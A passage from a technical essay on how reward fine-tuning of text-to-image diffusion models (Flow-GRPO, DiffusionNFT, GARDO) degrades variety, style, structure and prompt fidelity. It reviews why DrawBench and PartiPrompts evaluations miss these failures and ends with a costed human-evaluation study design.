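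He and colleagues measured variety on DrawBench, with four images per prompt. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's automatic score, using Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. They also tested their own addition, GARDO, which applies the penalty only to images with suspiciously high rewards and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest. Every column except the GenEval score was measured on DrawBench prompts, and the variety figures appear to be distances multiplied by 100.

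| Model | GenEval | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Flow-GRPO with GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| DiffusionNFT, no penalty | 0.94 | 4.23 | 21.85 | 0.62 | 28.8 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
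| DiffusionNFT, with penalty | 0.90 | 4.55 | 21.96 | 0.89 | 29.0 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| DiffusionNFT with GARDO | 0.95 | 5.23 | 22.59 | 1.10 | 29.2 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

The last row is the most worrying. Variety fell by a third, but all five quality and alignment scores rose, so a standard automatic comparison on DrawBench would show a clear success. The ordinary penalty preserved some of the quality scores much better than it preserved variety.

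A human study with one image per model would miss this loss. Imagen's sets of eight would make it visible, but the raters judged quality and alignment, and eight similar, attractive images could easily win on both.

Raters also can't reliably judge which set is "more varied" unless they are told which attribute to compare. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, tested different ways of asking on sets of images with known answers. When the question didn't specify the kind of variety, raters were right about 30% of the time with sets of four and 27% with sets of eight, roughly what guessing would achieve. Naming an attribute, such as the colour of an apple, raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four but only 53.3% for sets of eight. Asking raters to count the different colours first raised accuracy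 on the larger sets to 77.9%.

A model that ignores the prompt can produce very varied images, so more variety isn't always better. Some loss of variety may also be an improvement. If the prompt asks for two cats and the base model draws one, two or three, a model that reliably draws two will produce less varied images. *T-DIG* (2026) guards against rewarding the wrong kind of variety by having raters score sets of four images for both variety and match to the prompt. One of its two win rates counts a set as the winner only if it is more varied and matches the prompt at least as well.

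Comparisons between tuning methods also need to hold the reward constant, because a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, at the same reward, adding a term that acts directly on the spread of images gave up to 29% more variety than the usual penalty, which means much of the loss is avoidable.

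Loss of variety matters more to users who want several different images, such as a designer who asks for four ideas and gets the same one four times. Someone who generates one picture of a snail for a worksheet may never notice.

### One style on every prompt

A model can also produce the same look for different prompts. Reward models trained on votes learn the average taste of their voters, along with errors of their own, and tuning pushes every image toward both. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* describes an oily, over-rendered image generated from a prompt for a minimalist picture. HPSv2.1 gave it a high score, but people didn't. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowered the image's score.

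The same researchers wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for specific faces, art styles, layouts and tones. For styles and tones, they added keywords to ordinary requests from PartiPrompts, such as asking for a Rococo painting of "a silver fire hydrant next to a sidewalk". They compared FLUX.1-dev with a version tuned on HPSv2.1 using Flow-GRPO.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1, the training reward | 0.310 | 0.367 |
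| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 |
| Coverage of art styles (higher is more varied) | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| Variation in tone (higher is more varied) | 0.408 | 0.168 |
| Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 |

Any team can easily compute the tone measure, which is the sum of the standard deviations of the images' saturation, brightness and contrast across the whole set. Tuning cut this sum by more than half.

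People noticed the change too. Twenty evaluators compared images from five models and chose the model that best showed the requested variety without repetition. For tone, they chose the base model 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7% of the time.

A standard side-by-side study could reach the opposite result. Suppose 60% of people prefer the tuned model's glossy picture to the base model's for each prompt. The tuned model would then win about 60% of the votes on DrawBench, even if its 200 pictures all had the same finish. Raters judge one prompt at a time, so their votes don't measure repetition across prompts.

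Automatic scorers miss the same problem. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) collects DrawBench results for several versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on preferences. All of them beat the base model on PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic score, but these scores would be just as high if all the images shared one style.

Evaluators can expose the problem by showing raters one sheet of images per model, drawn from many prompts, and asking which sheet looks more repetitive. They can also request styles unlike those the reward model scores highly, such as a muted or black-and-white photograph. A glossy, colourful image then fails to match its prompt, which even an ordinary side-by-side comparison should reveal. PartiPrompts labels style requests as Style & Format, while most of DrawBench's are among its Reddit prompts.

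FID offers a rough automatic check for reward hacking. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes versions of SDXL with mild, moderate and severe reward hacking, in which contrast, vibrancy and colour had shifted. It measures the damage as the FID between each version and a more cautiously tuned one. FID measures how much the images changed, but people still have to judge whether they improved.

A KL penalty may only delay the change in style. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. The Flow-GRPO team reported the opposite, that a well-chosen penalty preserved image quality at the same reward. The DiffusionNFT results from He and colleagues fall between the two. Their model trained with the penalty scored 0.90 on GenEval, compared with 0.94 without it, and had much better quality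 scores, but it still lost over a third of the base model's variety.

### Artefacts and distorted structure

Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro on four rewards: a preference score, an object detector, a language model that checks the prompt, and the first two combined. All four tuned models produced images with structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

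The researchers then tested whether reward models can detect such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one faulty image for the same prompt, and checked which image scored higher. Ties counted as half.

| Scorer | Share of pairs in which the clean image scored higher |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| Object detector | 58% |
| HPSv2 | 53% |
| DeQA | 51% |
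| Aesthetic score | 42% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the results for HPSv2 and DeQA are indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic score did worse, rating the faulty image higher more often than the correct one. Tuning a generator on these scores therefore does little to discourage extra arms, and may even reward an extra arm that comes with brighter colours.

This also weakens the automatic checks on DrawBench described earlier, which relied partly on DeQA and the aesthetic score. DeQA fell sharply when Flow-GRPO damaged overall image quality, so it can probably detect noise and blur, but it is much less useful for spotting errors such as a chair with five legs.

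Some tuning methods seem more likely to cause artefacts than others. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL and DRaFT, which follow the reward model's gradient directly, often produced over-detailed images with fine-grained noise. The researchers suggest that direct access to the gradient makes a reward model's weaknesses easier to exploit.

Human raters can see most of these faults, but they usually aren't asked about them. If one image has lovely light and a hand with six fingers, and the other is dull but correct, a rater who spends 14 seconds on the pair could reasonably choose either. The study would record the preference but not the faulty hand. It would be better to show raters one image at a time and ask, "Is anything in this picture broken, duplicated or physically impossible?" Asking them to mark where the fault is would also make them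 look more carefully.

Hong and colleagues tried to automate this question with a vision-language model, adjusting its instructions on about 200 example images. The model chose the clean image in 80% of the pairs. When they added its score to the HPSv2 reward for the larger Janus-Pro, realism rose to 0.66, above the base model's 0.55, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. That drop may be acceptable, since some of the original aesthetic gain probably came from excessive colour.

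### Prompt details that the reward ignores

Reward fine-tuning can degrade any aspect of an image that the reward doesn't measure. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* describes two typical patterns. Models tuned on human preferences tend to repeat certain styles and templates. Models tuned on checkable goals, such as the right number of objects, tend to simplify or omit the background. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* also identifies white backgrounds as one sign of reward hacking.

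Preference tuning can make a model worse at following simple instructions. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse* reports that FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.52 after tuning on HPSv2.1. Tuned models also could no longer draw some characters that the base model could, including Iron Man.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trade-off works in both directions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP score alone and tracked two alignment scores, CLIP and ICT, and two preference scores, HPS and HP.

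| Training step | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 200 | +3.4% | +0.3% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| 300 | +6.6% | +4.5% | −2.6% | −1.0% |
| 400 | +7.3% | +6.2% | −2.8% | −4.4% |

For the first 200 steps, alignment improved with almost no loss in HP. Between steps 300 and 400, the CLIP score rose by less than one percentage point while HP fell by more than three. Evaluating only the final model would not reveal that an earlier checkpoint had a better trade-off between the two.

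Ba and colleagues trace the problem to differences in the highest reward each prompt can reach. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest reward varied considerably between prompts. Many methods aim for the same target C on every prompt by minimising C − r(x, c). Ba and colleagues argue that when an image can't reach the target without exploiting the reward model, training produces one that exploits it. The constant itself can't be the cause, because its value doesn't affect the direction of training. Their argument makes more sense as a point about when to stop, since training keeps pushing the reward up on every prompt, including those where the only remaining way to raise it is to exploit the reward model.

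They also looked for prompts on which every score fell. After tuning on ICT, the model beat the base on 57% of PartiPrompts by ICT's own score. But all four scorers rated the tuned image lower on 166 of the 1,632 prompts (10.2%) and higher on only 125 (7.7%). If the two models were equally good and the scorers independent, each figure would be about 6%, so the 10.2% isn't alarming by itself. However, unanimous losses outnumbered unanimous wins, which suggests that the 57% win rate was a poor summary of what tuning had done.

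Side-by-side questions about alignment are more likely to detect a missing object than a missing background, because many prompts don't specify a background. An image of the two objects on plain white fully matches the DrawBench prompt "A green apple and a black backpack", even if the base model would have put them on a kitchen table. Raters might notice that the picture is dull, or they might prefer it because it looks clean.

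Evaluators can make these failures easier to spot by adding prompts that specify the setting, light and background, so that leaving them out is an error. They can also break each prompt into a checklist, as the automatic test in the EPIC study did, and have raters tick off what they see. Evaluators can then identify which details disappeared, instead of learning only that something did from a vote for the better match.

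### Decline on plain prompts

Plain prompts leave most of the image up to the generator, so they are useful for exposing its tendencies. Hong and colleagues use "a photo of a cow" to show that tuning on HPSv2 tended to produce unnatural colours, while tuning on the object detector or the prompt checker often caused duplication or distortion. The DiverseGRPO team found that for "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", a model tuned with Flow-GRPO drew nearly the same face from the same angle every time. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) uses simple animal prompts to illustrate reward hacking. It attributes repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns to applying the same reward at every denoising step, which encourages shortcuts that raise the total score.

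Simple prompts probably suffer because the base model already handles them well. Fine-tuning can do little to improve an image of a cow, but it can still raise the reward by making the grass brighter and the sky more dramatic.

DrawBench has some plain prompts, mainly in Colors and Counting, but they are short tests of particular skills, and none is about an ordinary person. PartiPrompts covers plain requests much better, since about a third of its prompts are in the Standard tier. Even so, a tuned model can get worse at simple prompts and still have an overall win rate above 50%. If it wins 60% of the prompts in the two harder tiers but only 40% of those in the Standard tier, its overall win rate is about 53%. That is a statistically significant improvement on 1,600 prompts, but users who mostly make simple requests would get a worse model.

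A team can find this out with the existing prompts by reporting the Standard tier separately and keeping the Basic prompts that some studies have dropped.

### Decline on unfamiliar prompts

A tuned model is trained only on the prompts in its tuning set, and a reward model, as He and colleagues point out, is accurate only for images like those it learned from. Either limit can cause problems on other prompts or images.

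He and colleagues tuned one model to write text in images. Without a penalty, its text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52, meaning it had become worse at drawing ordinary objects as requested. All five automatic quality and alignment scores on DrawBench also fell, so in this case DrawBench did reveal the damage, even though only 21 of its 200 prompts are in the Text category.

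Skills learned in tuning can also carry over to unfamiliar requests. The model tuned on GenEval didn't get worse at rendering text. In another experiment, the team trained models on prompts with one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model drew the right number 1% of the time, Flow-GRPO without a penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume a decline without measuring it.

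DrawBench and PartiPrompts are a weak test of how a fine-tuned model handles unfamiliar requests, because many of their prompts resemble those commonly used for tuning, and both suites leave out whole areas, such as prompts in languages other than English. If fine-tuning makes a model worse at a kind of request that a suite leaves out, raters can't detect it from that suite's images, whatever question they are asked.

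Unfamiliar prompts must be unlike those in the particular tuning set used. One way to find them is to embed the tuning prompts and a large pool of real requests, then choose the requests furthest from their nearest tuning prompt. A person should then read the selection, because the most distant prompts in a public log are often gibberish.

### Is the list or the procedure to blame?

A sceptic could say that a badly damaged image looks bad whatever the prompt, so evaluators should ask better questions and keep the prompt lists as they are.

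Much of the evidence supports the sceptic. He et al. found lower quality scores and less variety on DrawBench, although it was not designed to detect these failures. Their experiment also isolates the effect of the evaluation procedure unusually well, because the prompts and images stayed the same. The DiffusionNFT model with GARDO looked better than its base when the images were scored one at a time, but comparing the images with each other showed that it had lost a third of its variety, a result that did not require a different prompt list.

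Other studies can't settle the matter because they changed the prompts and the evaluation method together. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse* used one set of prompts for human judgments of single images and another for human judgments of variety. Ba and colleagues ran their automatic scorers on PartiPrompts but had ten people judge images for 300 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. Those people preferred the tuned model to the base model in 76% of comparisons, but we don't know whether they would have preferred it on PartiPrompts.

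The sceptic's argument is weakest for mild or narrow damage. A model that has become slightly worse at faces can pass a test with few faces, and a fault that appears only with long prompts won't show up with short ones. Developers also most need a test in these cases, because they can see severe damage by looking at a few dozen pictures.

| Failure | Are the suites' prompts enough? | What usually hides it | What exposes it |
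|---|---|---|---|
| Less variety between seeds | Yes | One image per model | Several seeds, and a question about a named attribute |
| One style on every prompt | Mostly | Judging each prompt separately | Sheets of images from many prompts, and requests for contrasting styles |
| Artefacts | Mostly, except for people | A general question about quality | A direct question about faults |
| Lost details | Partly | A single vote on alignment | Checklists, and prompts that specify the setting |
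| Decline on plain prompts | PartiPrompts yes, DrawBench partly | An overall average | A separate result for plain prompts |
| Decline on unfamiliar prompts | No | A fixed, public list | New prompts unlike the tuning set |

The sceptic is right about the first three failures, where better questions matter more than new prompts. The fourth and fifth need both, and the last is a problem with the prompt list.

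### A worked study

A developer could use the following study to check one reward fine-tuning run for all six failures and decide which checkpoint, if any, to release.

The study compares the base model with four checkpoints from one training run, saved at steps that the developer fixes in advance: an early one, a middle one, the release candidate, and one trained far beyond it. The last is a control, because if raters find nothing wrong even with a deliberately overtrained model, the study probably isn't sensitive enough. Using a single run saves money. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that each new setting of the KL penalty needed a separate 32-hour run on H100 graphics processors, and that a penalty strength that suited SDXL made the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 break down.

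There are 800 prompts in three groups:

- 400 come from the suites, with 100 drawn at random from DrawBench and 300 from PartiPrompts.
- 200 are new plain prompts about everyday subjects, including people, that the base model usually gets right.
- 200 are unfamiliar prompts from real users, chosen for being unlike the tuning set.

The developer should choose the plain prompts by looking at one batch of the base model's images, then generate new images for the study. Reusing the first batch would compare the tuned model against the base model's luckiest images and make tuning look harmful.

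Each model generates eight images per prompt, or 32,000 in total. At five seconds per image, that takes about 44 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about $130 at $3 an hour. Raters see randomly selected images, with no program picking the best ones. The images appear in random order, without the models' names.

| Task | How many | Total tasks | Seconds each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
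| Choose between base and tuned images, once for looks and once for match to the prompt, with ties allowed | 800 prompts × 4 checkpoints × 3 raters | 9,600 | 20 | 53 |
| Mark artefacts and missing details in a single image | 800 prompts × 5 models × 2 raters | 8,000 | 20 | 44 |
| Count the versions of a named attribute in two sets of eight, then choose the more varied set | 100 prompts × 4 checkpoints × 3 raters | 1,200 | 32 | 11 |
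| Choose the more repetitive of two sheets, each with images from 16 prompts | 50 pairs of sheets × 4 checkpoints × 3 raters | 600 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | | 19,400 | | 113 |

The 32 seconds for the third task is the average time in Albuquerque and colleagues' study, and the other times are estimates. At $20 an hour, including the recruitment website's fee, the ratings cost about $2,300. Control questions and a small pilot would bring the total to roughly $2,600. An afternoon of scoring with PickScore costs far less, which helps explain why so many researchers use automatic scorers.

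If opinions vary between prompts as much as in the earlier example, each checkpoint's win rate has a margin of error of about 2.3 points for all 800 prompts and 4.6 points for a group of 200. The second task would usually detect a rise in the share of faulty images from 10% to 15%. The two tasks about sameness can detect only large differences, around 64:36 for the sets of eight and 70:30 for the sheets. That should be enough to detect the sort of collapse that Flow-GRPO reports after tuning on PickScore without a penalty.

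The design also separates the effects of the prompts from those of the questions, because raters answer the traditional questions on new prompts and the new questions on the suite prompts. If raters report artefacts on the suite prompts only when asked about them directly, the traditional questions were inadequate. If the traditional questions reveal a loss only on new prompts, the suite lacked the prompts needed to expose it.

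A vision-language model could help check the 28,000 images that raters don't see in the second task. In Ba and colleagues' test on 200 samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts about reward hacking 90.5% of the time. But if only 5% of images are faulty and the model is right 90.5% of the time on both faulty and good images, about two thirds of the images it flags will be fine. People could use the flags to decide where to look, but the model's count of faults would be much too high.

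The main result is a graph with the average training reward on the horizontal axis and the human win rate against the base model on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group of prompts. Suppose the reward rises at every checkpoint, while the overall win rates are 54%, 59%, 57% and 48%. People's preferences stopped following the reward somewhere after the second checkpoint, which is reward overoptimisation. The second and third checkpoints are too close to separate by votes alone. If the third also wins only 42% on plain prompts and has more artefacts, the developer should choose the second.

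Choosing the best of several checkpoints by score makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is, so the developer should choose it using half of the prompts and report its score on the other half. The margin of error on the reported score is then about 3.3 points.

A team that can't afford all this could add just the two sameness tasks to its usual comparison. They take 16 hours of rating, cost a little over $300, and test for the two failures that a comparison of single images is least able to show.
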